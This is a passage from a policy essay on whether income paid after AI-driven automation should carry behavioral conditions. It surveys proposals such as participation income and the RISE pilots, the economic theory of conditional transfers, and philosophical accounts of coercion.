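# Behavioral Conditions on Post-Automation Income and the Risk of Coercion

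## Proposals to attach conditions to income after automation

Most working-age people live on wages, their own or a household member's. Governments add pensions, unemployment insurance and welfare, but they fund these programs largely by taxing wages and designed them for a society in which most adults can find a job. If machines took over most paid work, many people would need another regular income. The government or common fund that paid it would have to decide whether to ask for anything in return.

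A behavioral condition is a rule that makes an income depend on what the recipient does or refrains from doing. Governments have long required people on unemployment benefit to look for work, and many poorer countries run conditional cash transfers, which pay poor households that meet conditions, usually school attendance and health visits. Proposals for income after automation borrow from both. Some would pay only people who study, volunteer, care for others or seek work. Some writers predict that limits on having children would follow.

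A person's outside option is what they would have to live on if they refused a condition. Today it usually includes the chance of a job, even a bad one. Automation could take that chance away, so a rule that seems mild while employers are hiring might put much more pressure on people once hiring has stopped.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, governments will probably need "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". He calls lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous. An Anthropic page with the same title describes three scenarios for the United States. At about 5% unemployment, the company favors training grants, wage insurance and wider access to investment accounts. At 10%, its priority is larger unemployment insurance. If unemployment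 reaches unprecedented levels, the task becomes replacing the income of a large share of the workforce, and Anthropic says it is less certain of the right answers in that case.

These are scenarios, not forecasts, but the difference between the 10% case and the worst one matters a good deal for conditions. Unemployment insurance normally requires recipients to search for work, which makes sense while there are jobs to find. When jobs are scarce, a government that still wants something in return has to choose another activity and specify who decides whether a recipient has done it.

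### Conditions, eligibility rules, labels and tax incentives

SNAP, the main food aid program in the United States, attaches behavioral conditions to its benefits. Under its strictest work rule, as the Congressional Research Service described it in 2025, adults who are able to work and have no dependents may receive SNAP for only 3 months in a 36-month period unless they work or join a work program for at least 80 hours a month. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, has a newer rule. States must apply it by January 1, 2027 to adults in the group that the Affordable Care Act added to the program, according to Ballotpedia's *Reform proposals related to work requirements for public assistance programs*. These adults can qualify through 80 hours a month of work or community service, through at least half-time study, or by reporting a monthly income of at least 80 times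 the federal hourly minimum wage, which is $580 at $7.25 an hour. The Medicaid activities are close to those proposed for a world with little work.

An eligibility rule concerns who a person is or what they have, such as age, residence or income. Alaska, for instance, pays a yearly dividend from its oil fund to people who lived in the state for the whole previous calendar year. Programs often combine eligibility rules with behavioral conditions, as SNAP does with its income ceiling and 80-hour condition. The distinction can blur, since people can move to Alaska to qualify for the dividend, and the Medicaid earnings test uses income as proof of work. As a rough test, a rule is a behavioral condition if the payer monitors what recipients do and can stop the money because of it.

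A labeled transfer is cash that the payer presents as being for a particular purpose, without checking how it is spent or penalizing other uses. Britain's Winter Fuel Payment, for example, is labeled as money for heating, but pensioners may spend it on anything.

Amodei proposes a tax break for firms that keep their staff. A firm that lays people off loses the tax break but still has its revenue, whereas a person who fails a condition on their main income may have nothing else coming in. The Earned Income Tax Credit in the United States comes close to placing a behavioral condition on individuals. It pays cash to low earners, including many who owe no income tax, but nothing to people without earnings.

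A few more terms recur in the proposals. A sanction cuts or stops a payment because the recipient did not meet a condition. The income floor is the part of an income that the recipient gets whatever they do. Targeting means limiting a program or its conditions to one group, usually the poor. Compliance cost is the time, effort, money and privacy that a recipient gives up to meet a condition and prove they met it.

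### Proposals without conditions

An unconditional basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or behavioral condition. The Basic Income Earth Network, an international association that promotes the idea, uses much the same definition. On its site, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) groups Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as company heads who see a need for a basic income, but their own statements differ more than this grouping suggests.

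Amodei names two possible mechanisms: universal basic income, financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and universal capital accounts. He attaches no conditions to either because he thinks policy cannot directly supply meaning and purpose. In his view, people need these as well as money, and meaning is ultimately more important than money. Government can provide for people and give society time to work out the rest.

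Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, proposes a larger income. In a post on X on April 17, 2026, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He added that the program would not cause inflation, because the output of AI and robots would grow far more than the money supply. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reported that he repeated the prediction at the White House in September. The word "unconditionally" comes from Fortune (2026), which also observed that he had said little else about how the income would work. His post does not make clear whether the income would go to everybody or only to people whom AI has put out of work. The second option would need an eligibility rule and some way of proving why a job disappeared.

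Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved away from basic income. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the change to an interview with the chief executive of The Atlantic on April 30, 2026. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as saying that a fixed cash payment does not meet the coming need and that he now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities". Compute means computing capacity, which a person could use or perhaps sell. Ownership might be harder to make conditional than a monthly payment, because a government would have to take away something a person already holds. That depends on the legal form, though, since a fund that keeps the shares and pays out dividends could set conditions on the dividends.

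None of these statements binds anyone. A legislature would write the terms, and the conditional proposals show what it might write.

### Participation income, the social investment stipend and conditional basic income

Anthony Atkinson, a British economist who studied inequality, made the oldest of the conditional proposals in *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), which was not about AI. A participation income is a basic income for people who do some recognized useful activity. Atkinson kept two features of basic income, payment to each individual and no means test, but dropped the third, payment without conditions.

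Atkinson's list of qualifying situations covered employees and the self-employed, people in approved education or training, those caring for children or for elderly or disabled dependents, and those doing approved voluntary work. It also covered people unable to work because of sickness or disability, unemployed people available for work, and people past pension age. The word "approved" implies that some public body would decide which courses and voluntary work count. In *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015), he later suggested that people could combine activities to make up a week of about 35 hours and receive a fraction of the payment for fewer hours.

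Atkinson attached the condition because he thought voters would resist paying people who chose to contribute nothing, and that without a compromise Britain would be left with ever more means testing, which he regarded as worse. Someone who failed the condition would lose the participation income but could still turn to the rest of the welfare system, since he meant the payment to complement social insurance. He did not set out graduated sanctions. The list is so broad that few people would fail, yet almost everyone would have to prove their participation so that the state could exclude those few.

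Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and investor who once ran Google's business in China, proposed a social investment stipend as a response to automation in *AI Superpowers* (2018). The government would pay a respectable salary to people who spend their time on care work, community service or education. Care work includes raising young children and looking after an aging parent. People doing community service would register with an established organization and commit to a number of hours. Education could mean training for a new job or taking classes that turn a hobby into a career.

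Lee objects that basic income is a "painkiller" that dulls the harm of automation but leaves people without a role. He wants a public stipend, funded by heavy taxes on the companies that profit from AI, to give care and service the standing that paid jobs have now. The stipend would supplement the existing safety net, so a person who declined the activities would keep whatever welfare they qualified for. Lee asks how anyone could tell whether a person is really doing their care work, and which kinds of service should count, but he leaves both questions open. Care is harder to check than service, because an organization can sign off a volunteer's hours, while mostly only the family sees what happens at home. A program would have to inspect homes or take people at their word.

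In *A World Without Work* (2020), the economist Daniel Susskind proposes what he calls a conditional basic income. He argues that an unconditional basic income addresses how to share out wealth but neglects whether people feel that their fellow citizens are giving something back. Paid work and the taxes on it currently provide that feeling. If only some people worked, they might come to resent supporting everyone else, and Susskind expects solidarity to weaken. Under his proposal, people with jobs would contribute through their work and taxes, and people without them would contribute through activities such as the arts, teaching or care.

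Susskind leaves each community to decide through politics which activities count as a contribution, so neighboring communities might choose very differently. He also asks who belongs to the community, and points to Native American tribes that share casino revenue and have had bitter disputes over membership. By the definitions above, membership is an eligibility rule and the duty to contribute is a behavioral condition, and the same political body would control both. Susskind gives no schedule of sanctions, so it is unclear what a person would lose by refusing to contribute.

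Amodei disagrees with Lee and Susskind, who think that paying people to contribute will produce purpose or solidarity. He thinks policy should secure people's income and leave purpose alone. Susskind's argument also has an internal problem, because if people study or volunteer to keep their income, their neighbors may not see the activity as giving back.

### The RISE pilots

The most detailed terms come from the American Idea Foundation, founded by Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. In August 2026 it published a white paper on RISE (Resources for Independence, Stability, and Employment) pilots, which states would run. Graham (2026), in *How technology can build a better safety net, according to Paul Ryan*, describes pilots that would digitize benefits and connect them, much as a phone wallet holds several cards. Ryan told Graham that the aim is to address the causes of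 poverty passed from one generation to the next and help people become self-sufficient.

RISE is primarily a welfare reform, and its link to automation is the debate over basic income. Ryan also co-chairs the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, where his stated aim is for AI to preserve "the dignity of work". On August 31, 2026, he presented RISE as the better alternative to basic income, arguing that recent trials show that "unconditional cash reduces labor force participation and earnings".

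The fullest public criticism comes from a supporter of basic income. Santens (2026), in *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That*, reports these terms:

- Participants complete at least 10 hours of approved activities every week.
- They meet an assigned caseworker in person every week.
- Missing the requirements cuts the benefit by 8.3%, and by another 8.3% for each further week.
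- A lifetime limit applies, on the model of the five-year cap in TANF, the main federal cash welfare program.

Santens also objects to government control over what recipients may buy with the benefit.

Santens agrees with part of the RISE plan, which would merge seven programs into one benefit: SNAP, food aid for mothers and small children, TANF, help with energy bills, child care subsidies, the Earned Income Tax Credit and the refundable part of the child tax credit. At present, each program reduces its support separately as earnings rise. For each extra dollar earned, SNAP benefits fall by 30 cents, housing vouchers by another 30 cents, and SSI, a cash benefit for elderly and disabled people, by 50 cents, so a person with all three can end up poorer for earning more. Santens infers from the charts in the white paper that the merged benefit would shrink by only about 17 cents per dollar.

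The merger would also let one missed week reduce food aid, child care money and tax credits together, whereas today failing one program's requirements usually leaves the others in place. Housing vouchers and Medicaid are not among the seven merged programs, so some support would continue.

The size of the sanction depends on how the cuts combine. Since 8.3% is one-twelfth, the natural reading is that each consecutive missed week removes another twelfth of the original benefit. A family with a benefit of $300 a week would then receive $275 after one missed week, $150 after six and nothing after twelve. If each cut took effect at once, the family would lose $1,950 of the $3,600 due over those twelve weeks. If each cut instead took 8.3% of the remaining benefit, the family would still receive about $106 a week after twelve missed weeks, and its total loss would be about $1,460. It matters just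 as much whether the full benefit returns as soon as the participant complies again.

RISE is lighter than existing rules in some respects. SNAP's condition of 80 hours a month is about 18 hours a week, compared with 10 under RISE. A person who fails the SNAP condition loses food aid entirely after three months, while RISE would reduce the payment in steps over about the same period. But RISE also requires a weekly meeting in person, a burden that is no smaller for someone who already has a job, and it applies to parents. Santens gives the example of a parent who misses a meeting because a child is ill. The cut then reduces the income that supports the child.

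The lifetime limit is the condition least suited to automation, because a participant could complete every hour, attend every meeting and still lose the benefit when the time ran out. That is defensible if jobs are available by then, but in Anthropic's worst scenario, the limit would cut people off while a large share of the workforce needed its income replaced.

Ryan's reason for preferring RISE also needs qualifying. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, which co-hosts his AI commission, reports that across the 30 randomized trials in the United States with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. This does not refute Ryan, because only four of the trials paid 500 people or more, and an average over many small trials can hide a fall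 in employment in the large ones. But "recent trials show" overstates the evidence from the trials as a group.

A RISE pilot might not settle the matter either, because it would lower the penalty on earning and impose the 10-hour rule at the same time. If employment rose, a state could not tell which change had caused it unless it also gave some participants the merged benefit without the hours requirement. Milton Friedman's negative income tax, which Santens presents as the better model, would provide that comparison because it is a single cash benefit that shrinks gradually as earnings rise and has no behavioral requirements.

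| Proposal | What recipients must do | Who judges | What they lose on failure | Coverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: basic income or capital accounts | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing | A large part of the labor force, or everyone | Lasting fall in demand for labor |
| Musk: universal high income | Nothing, on Fortune's description | Nobody | Nothing | Everyone, or people AI puts out of work | Unemployment from AI |
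| Altman: collective ownership | No condition named | Open | Open | The public at large | Fixed cash will not be enough |
| Atkinson: participation income | Work, study, care, volunteering or job search, with exemptions for age and ill health | A public body that approves activities | The payment; social insurance stays | Nearly all adults | Political support without means testing |
| Lee: social investment stipend | Care, community service or education | Host organizations for service; open for care | The stipend; the safety net stays | People who choose to take part | Purpose and respect for unpaid work |
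| Susskind: conditional basic income | Contribute through a job or in another recognized way | The community, through politics | Open | Members of the community | Solidarity between those with and without jobs |
| RISE, as Santens reports it | 10 hours of approved activity and a caseworker meeting each week | The state program and its caseworkers | 8.3% more for each missed week | Low-income participants in state pilots | Work and self-sufficiency |

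## What economic theory says about conditions when wages disappear

Atkinson wanted a condition to win over voters, Lee wanted one to give people a respected role, and Susskind hoped one would keep people with jobs from resenting people without them. Economists usually start with a presumption against conditions. Someone who gets unconditional cash can still volunteer or take a class, so a condition only removes options and cannot make the recipient better off than the same cash without it. Anyone who proposes a condition therefore has to show that people choose badly for themselves or that the condition benefits somebody else.

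How well these arguments hold depends on how far automation goes. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call labor economically redundant when the machines that replace a worker cost less than the worker needs to live on. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which AI can do every essential task. The share of income that goes to human work tends to zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. If some essential tasks still need people, the wage share settles at a positive level and the older arguments still largely apply.

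### Reasons for a condition

Families may not take into account how their choices benefit other people, which is one argument for conditions. Das, Do and Özler (2005), in *Reassessing Conditional Cash Transfer Programs*, describe a program of free deworming pills in Kenyan schools that also helped untreated pupils and pupils at neighboring schools. When the price rose slightly from zero, use of the pills fell by 80%. The argument for requiring children to take such pills doesn't depend on wages, so automation wouldn't weaken it. The argument for requiring schooling is less clear, because part of the benefit to others comes from educated workers making their colleagues more productive, which would end with the jobs, though the benefit from lower crime might remain.

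For work itself, Korinek and Juelfs derive the best subsidy for a little more of one person's labor. In simplified notation it is

s = (B + b − p) / m

where B is the benefit to everyone else, b is the benefit to the worker apart from pay, p is the benefit the worker believes they get, and m is what one more dollar is worth to them. The wage does not appear, so the formula can justify a subsidy for work that produces nothing anyone would buy, provided the work holds a community together or keeps politics stable. It can also come out negative. Commuters slow each other down, and people who work long hours for status lower the standing of others, in which case the right policy is a tax on work. Either way the result is a modest payment or charge for working a bit more or less, which is a long way from a rule that stops a person's main income. Korinek and Juelfs also doubt that a society could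 agree on what B is. They conjecture that in the long run it would find better ways to produce these benefits, and they prefer an unconditional basic income.

Mistaken beliefs are another reason for conditions. In the Dominican Republic, the economist Robert Jensen found that eighth-grade students estimated the return to secondary school at a quarter to a third of the figure in income data. Among those who had underestimated it, learning the real figure raised secondary school graduation by 6 percentage points, without any condition. But Jensen measured the return in higher wages. If automation eliminated those wages, families who saw no financial return to school would be right, and a government would have to justify school on other grounds.

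People may also lack self-control. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of a man who lets his days pass in loneliness and would be happier with a regular schedule. Such problems could well matter more when nobody has to get up for work. But the evidence supports only a light condition, not the 10 hours in RISE, let alone Atkinson's 35. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that older adults benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week and gain little more beyond two. These volunteers had also chosen to volunteer, and the review finds that people generally fare worse when someone else decides whether they work.

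The best argument for imposing conditions on behalf of children is that interests within a household can conflict. Parents decide about school, but the child lives with the result, and a parent who needs the child's earnings now may choose less schooling than the child would have wanted. A condition can also strengthen the position of a mother who wants her daughter in school against a father who does not. The argument still applies after automation because children will still depend on their parents, although the need for a child's earnings will no longer be a source of conflict if children's labor is worth nothing.

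The disappearance of wages would also remove a less familiar benefit of school conditions. In *The Targeting Benefit of Conditional Cash Transfers*, Bergstrom and Dodds (2020) point out that these conditions direct money to families that have given up a child's earnings. They estimate that in Progresa, a large Mexican program, this benefit was almost as large as the welfare loss from excluding some poor families. Based on targeting alone, they estimate that 41% of the budget should have been conditional. If no child could earn anything, families would have no lost earnings to compensate.

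None of this covers an adult without children who declines to volunteer. Supporters of a condition for that person rely mostly on the political argument, which Atkinson also made, that taxpayers may give more to people who seem to be making an effort. Lindert and Vincensini (2008) studied press coverage of Bolsa Família, a Brazilian program that pays poor families whose children attend school. Critics mostly warned of dependency, and usually paired the warning with reports that officials were not enforcing the conditions.

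A page from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, explains what this implies for design. A condition meant to win votes should be easy to meet and symbolically important. If it forces people to change what they do, that is a drawback of keeping the program popular. A condition meant to correct bad choices succeeds only if behavior changes. Supporters of a participation income often want its condition to win votes and correct bad choices at the same time.

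The political reason for conditions is probably strongest partway through automation, when workers still pay much of the tax and many other people have no job. Chan and colleagues cite a recent American poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. If nearly everyone lived on the payment and taxes fell on capital, voters would have less reason to demand proof of effort.

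The last reason is screening. Workfare pays people only if they do an assigned job, such as building a road. Better-off people stay away because they can earn more elsewhere, so the government reaches the poor without checking anyone's income. But even today, participants give up other income to take part. In Argentina's Plan Jefes y Jefas, that income was worth about a third of the payment, according to Das and colleagues.

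When nobody can earn much by working, the rich would avoid a conditional payment mainly because they need the money less. Korinek and Juelfs argue that targeting then loses most of its point because the vast majority need support, and that capital income is harder for governments to measure than wages. They use this measurement problem to argue for paying everyone, but it could also support a condition that leads the rich to exclude themselves. Paying everyone is still favored because screening would save little. If 5% of people could do without the payment, a perfect screen would cut the bill by 5%, and the other 95% would have to meet the condition.

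### Who complies, who changes and who goes without

Das and colleagues use a simple model to show how households respond differently to a condition. A household spends its income on schooling and other things, and the government adds cash if schooling reaches a required level. Households that already buy that much schooling get the cash without having to change anything, so for them it is the same as unconditional cash. Others raise their schooling to the required level because the cash is worth it. They are better off than without the program but, unless one of the reasons above applies, worse off than with unconditional cash. The rest decide the cash isn't worth meeting the requirement and go without it.

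In five randomized trials of conditional cash transfers, that last group was often large. Anagol, Fujiwara and Navarrete (2025), in *Conditioning Out the Poor?*, count the eligible children who did not meet each program's most basic condition, enrollment in school. The share ranged from 9% in Nicaragua to 37% in Malawi. In Malawi, these children's households consumed 25% less than those of enrolled children. The gap was 4% to 6% in Mexico, Morocco and Tanzania, while in Nicaragua the households of unenrolled children consumed more.

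Anagol and colleagues then compare each program with a hypothetical unconditional one that spreads the same budget over all eligible children. Leaving aside any gain from extra schooling, Malawi's program delivered 67.5% as much welfare as the unconditional one, and the other four delivered between 93% and 100%. Malawi's loss was only partly due to the poverty of the excluded children. When the researchers chose the excluded children at random, the figure was still only 82%, because a given sum does more good when everyone gets some of it than when it all goes to some of them.

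Extra schooling can reverse the result. If meeting the condition raises a household's later consumption by 3%, every program except Malawi's does about as well as unconditional cash or better. But that gain comes largely from the earnings that schooling brings. If wages disappeared, much of the gain would disappear too, leaving less to offset the loss to excluded families.

### The same condition at different incomes

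A worked example shows why a uniform condition weighs on people so differently. Suppose a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that each extra dollar matters less the more they have. The government offers 1,000 a month to anyone who meets a condition, and meeting it has a cost k in time, effort or intrusion. Someone with other income y accepts if

ln(y + 1,000) − k ≥ ln(y)

which means they will bear any cost up to ln((y + 1,000)/y). For a person with 3,000 of other income, the limit is ln(4,000/3,000) = 0.29. For a person with 200 it is ln(1,200/200) = 1.79, about six times as much. On this scale, a cost of 0.29 is as bad as losing a quarter of one's income, and a cost of 1.79 is as bad as losing five-sixths of it.

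The last column of the table shows what happens if 600 of the 1,000 is an unconditional income floor and only 400 depends on the condition.

| Other income | Highest cost accepted, all 1,000 conditional | Highest cost accepted, 400 conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.41 |

If a condition imposes a burden of 0.5 on everyone and the full 1,000 is at stake, people with less than about 1,540 of other income will accept it, and people with more will refuse. If the government doubles the burden to 1.0, only those below about 580 will accept. The rule is the same for all, but in practice it governs only people too poor to refuse it, and the harsher it is, the poorer they are. If nearly all of the poorest recipients comply, that might only show how badly they need the money, though an official might conclude that the condition is light.

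The logarithm is a mild assumption. Anagol and colleagues use a standard function in which extra money loses its value even faster as income rises, and under it the person with 200 would put up with about 500 times the burden that the person with 3,000 would. The assumption that k is the same for everyone is less safe. It is why the model predicts that the poor comply most, whereas in four of the five trials the excluded were poorer. In Morocco, sending a child to school cost a family about 15% of its consumption in lost earnings, and the payment was worth only about 3%, so a poor family could sensibly refuse.

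A payment that replaces a wage would be much larger, so few people who could comply would refuse it. Those who went without it would mostly be people who could not do the activity or could not prove they had done it, for instance because of an undiagnosed illness. Automation would also move people down the table. A worker who earned 3,000 and now has 200 will accept six times the burden under the same rule.

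### Whether anyone could police a participation income

De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, argue that Atkinson's scheme would be either very costly to police or nearly meaningless. They first consider three drafts of the eligibility rule. One requires at least 10 hours a week of employment, charity work, university or college study, or care for a parent, child or spouse. Officials could apply it fairly easily, but it leaves out someone who nurses a neighbor, and people could set up charities just to qualify. A second pays anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity", which captures the intention but lets each caseworker decide what society values. A third lists every approved course, post and kind of care, and would be too long for recipients or overworked caseworkers to keep track of.

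Checking compliance is harder still. Payroll and enrollment records show who has a job or is studying, but no record shows who looks after a parent at home. Lee left this problem open for his stipend.

De Wispelaere and Stirton see three options, each of which would lose the scheme some of its supporters. Enforcing the broad rule strictly would be expensive and intrusive. If the state recognized only activities it could check easily, the scheme would become workfare and exclude the carers it was meant to recognize. If it kept the broad list and checked little, the scheme would amount to a basic income with added paperwork. They expect the coalition behind participation income to break up once it has to choose.

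Automation strengthens the case against conditions in one respect. Paid employment is the easiest activity to verify and would be the first to shrink, so a larger share of recipients would qualify through care and informal help. Software could make checking cheaper, but lower costs would not make monitoring people at home less intrusive.

The political theorist Stuart White defends participation income because he thinks fairness requires people who share in a society's product to give something back, and someone who holds this view can accept high administrative costs. Supporters of basic income who want participation income only as a compromise may not mind lax enforcement, since a symbolic condition could win the vote and still let nearly everyone qualify. The philosopher Brian Barry guessed that the scheme's expense and intrusiveness would lead a country either to abandon it or to drop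 the condition. De Wispelaere and Stirton answer that the same frustrations could lead the country to tighten the rules, and they have seen no convincing plan for moving from a participation income to an unconditional one.

The compromise reply is reasonable if the alternative is more means testing, as Atkinson feared, because means testing also requires caseworkers and proof. White's reply weakens as automation proceeds, because it depends on some people living off the work of others. If machines produce nearly everything, a person who does nothing takes little from anyone's labor, and the claim to reciprocity would have to come from the machines' owners.

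### Bargaining after wages

A legislature that starts with Atkinson's generous list can narrow it later. Today, people's ability to withhold their work or leave helps restrain governments and employers. If machines do the work, a strike does little harm, and other countries have little reason to admit people whose labor they do not need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to the state, arguing that governments that rely on their citizens' work and taxes have a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and that this reason weakens as AI takes over the work and supplies the revenue.

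While employers still need people, unconditional income gives workers bargaining power. Korinek and Juelfs show that when transfers let people work less, wages rise and workers can insist on better conditions. Cutting benefits forces people to work more, which lowers wages. These effects end once labor is redundant, so an unconditional payment would give recipients bargaining power only if it were introduced before then.

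The evidence comes from groups that already depend on someone else's money. Chan and colleagues cite research in which financial independence helped women leave unhappy marriages but did not raise divorce among satisfied women. After a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because women more often gave up paid work to raise children. Financial dependence in marriage thus makes it harder to leave and leaves people poorer if the marriage ends.

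The Gulf states are a national-scale example. In 2001, most of them employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Citizens in these jobs reported high wellbeing. After oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities. When the public objected, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression.

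Both cases fit the argument without proving it. The Gulf monarchies gave their citizens little political power before the cuts, so the repression may have resulted more from the form of government than from the source of income. Norway was a democracy before it had large oil revenues and has remained one. The analogy with marriage may understate the problem, since citizens can rarely leave a state the way spouses can leave a marriage.

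People without wages can still vote, and in a fully automated country most voters would live on the payment. They could defend it at elections if elections still decided policy. The first people displaced may be in a weaker position, because they would be a minority dependent on taxpayers with jobs. With 1,000 a month at stake, the person with 200 of other income would accept any condition whose burden was below 1.79 units of log utility, so an opponent of the payment could tighten the rules a long way before that person stopped complying.

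The form of the payment may matter too. Growiec and colleagues compare a basic income with universal basic capital, which gives each person a claim on a share of capital income. That claim grows automatically with the capital stock, whereas a basic income needs a rule to raise it, which capital owners would have an incentive to oppose. A shareholder depends less on each year's budget than a benefit recipient does, as long as the government cannot easily attach conditions to the shares.

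### Whether a per-head income requires limits on births

In *Universal Income and Population Control Are Inexorably Tied*, the technology writer Daniel Miessler likes the idea of basic income but predicts that it will lead to calls for population control. He reasons that basic income will become unavoidable as the population grows and jobs disappear. He argues that some recipients will have children and produce nothing, and that eventually too few producers will have to support too many others. He expects proposals to limit how many children people living only on basic income may have, to set income requirements for larger families, and to rate people's contribution to society before they may have more children. He admits he has not worked out the numbers.

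World population is rising, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. It estimated that women were having about 2.25 children each worldwide. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady without migration. South Korea's rate in 2024 was about 0.75. Many of the countries rich enough to pay a basic income are more worried about having too few children than too many.

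Miessler's argument also depends on the payment raising births a good deal. Guy Stecklov and colleagues (2007) tested for this effect with experimental data from cash programs in Honduras, Mexico and Nicaragua. The Honduran program had inadvertently given families a strong incentive to have another child, and it may have raised fertility by 2 to 4 percentage points. Stecklov's team found no net effect on births in the other two programs, which had no such incentive. This suggests that a payment's design matters more than the payment itself. A basic income that pays the full amount for every newborn would resemble the Honduran program, unlike one that starts at adulthood. A government worried about births could therefore pay less for children, an age-based eligibility rule, although larger families would then have less per person.

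The fear of having too few producers fits a partly automated economy better than a fully automated one. In the fully automated economy that Growiec and colleagues model, output grows with machines and hardly depends on how many people work. The payment per person can then rise if the fund's income grows faster than the population. For example, if income grows by 3% a year and the population by 1%, the payment can rise by about 2% a year. A shortage of land or energy could slow the growth of the fund's income, but an end to population growth would not slow it.

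Even if costs exceeded revenue, a per-head income would not require limits on births, because a legislature could instead raise taxes on capital, reduce the payment or lower the rate for children. Miessler's narrower prediction, that some people will call for such limits, is quite plausible, since people can resent other people's children whether or not the budget is short.

The argument is much stronger for digital minds, software whose interests would count morally as a person's do. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that such minds could copy themselves far faster than humans reproduce. If one mind and all its copies each made a copy every month, there would be more than a million of them after 20 months, while a human population growing by 1% a year takes about 70 years to double. No fund could grow fast enough to pay each copy a full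 income, so a society with such minds would have to limit copying, limit the payment or require whoever makes a copy to provide for it.

That conclusion holds only if the copies have moral status, the law entitles each of them to an income, and copying stays cheap. These conditions may never all be met at once. Human children take about two decades to raise and cost their parents a great deal, so the case for regulating copies does not support limits on human births.

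## When a conditional payment coerces and when consent holds

People with little other income will accept a much heavier condition for the same payment, about six times as heavy in the earlier example. Neither their acceptance nor their lack of alternatives settles whether they were coerced. A patient who agrees to urgent surgery has no good alternative, yet nobody accuses the surgeon of coercion, while a robber does coerce the victim who hands over a wallet. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what separates these two cases, and a conditional income has something in common with both.

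### Threats, offers and baselines

Most of the modern debate starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion*. Scott Anderson's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of Nozick's definition. P coerces Q if and only if:

- P aims to keep Q from doing something;
- P communicates a claim to Q;
- according to the claim, P will respond in a way that makes doing it less attractive to Q than not doing it;
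- Q finds the claim credible;
- Q does not do it;
- Q holds back partly to make P's response less likely.

The payer of a conditional income wants to prevent noncompliance, such as skipping a training course, and responds to it by stopping the money. The last two requirements narrow the definition considerably by excluding parents who would have sent their children to school anyway. They also exclude people who refuse and lose the payment, because the threat failed, although these people may end up worst off. Some later writers drop the requirement that coercion succeed and look only at what the coercer does. That suits public policy better, since a rule that leaves people destitute is just as harsh when some of them have refused to obey it.

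Threats and offers can take the same form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as Anderson notes, from a company selling a drug. A proposal is a threat rather than an offer if refusing it would leave a person worse off than the baseline, the situation used for comparison.

In a well-known example from Nozick, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave performs a task. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a statistical baseline, what people would normally expect to happen, from a moral baseline, what ought to happen. The proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline, because the slave normally expects a beating, but a threat by the moral baseline, because nobody ought to beat him or own him at all.

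Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline. In another of his examples, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands a disagreeable task. Morally, the dealer should sell nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new demand is a threat.

Recipients' preferences alone cannot show whether a conditional income is coercive, because recipients would nearly always prefer the money without conditions. Anderson makes a similar point against Michael Gorr, who wanted to judge every case by preferences. Customers would prefer free electricity, but a company does not coerce them by cutting off those who don't pay.

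Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies on rights instead, and its two-part test has become the usual starting point. A proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave them worse off than they ought to be, typically because the proposer would violate a right or fail in a duty, and if they have no reasonable choice but to accept. Garnett's *Coercion* (2018) illustrates the test with two pharmacists who each refuse to hand over an urgently needed medicine for less than $50. One runs a private shop where $50 is a fair price. The other works for a public service that must dispense the medicine free, and wants a bribe. The customer faces the same choice with each, but only the corrupt pharmacist coerces, because the customer already has a right to the medicine from the public service.

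### Whether an offer can coerce

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects that an account based on rights turns a dispute about freedom into one about justice. If nobody can tell whether a proposal coerces until they have settled what each side owes the other, the charge of coercion adds little. He keeps the normally expected course of events as his baseline and asks whether the person making an offer is actively preventing the other person from getting something better. In his example, A kidnaps Q and abandons him on an island where A owns a factory with terrible jobs. The next day A offers him one, and B, who owns the island's only other factory, makes the same offer. Zimmerman grants that both exploit Q, but says only A coerces him, because A is keeping him from the better jobs on the mainland.

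Joel Feinberg went further with the case of a millionaire who offers to pay for a life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child if she will have sex with him. The millionaire did not cause the illness, and the offer gives her an option she lacked, but Feinberg held that he coerces her because she must either comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. Anderson objects that Feinberg measures coercion by the pressure a person feels, so an extremely tempting offer could also count as coercion.

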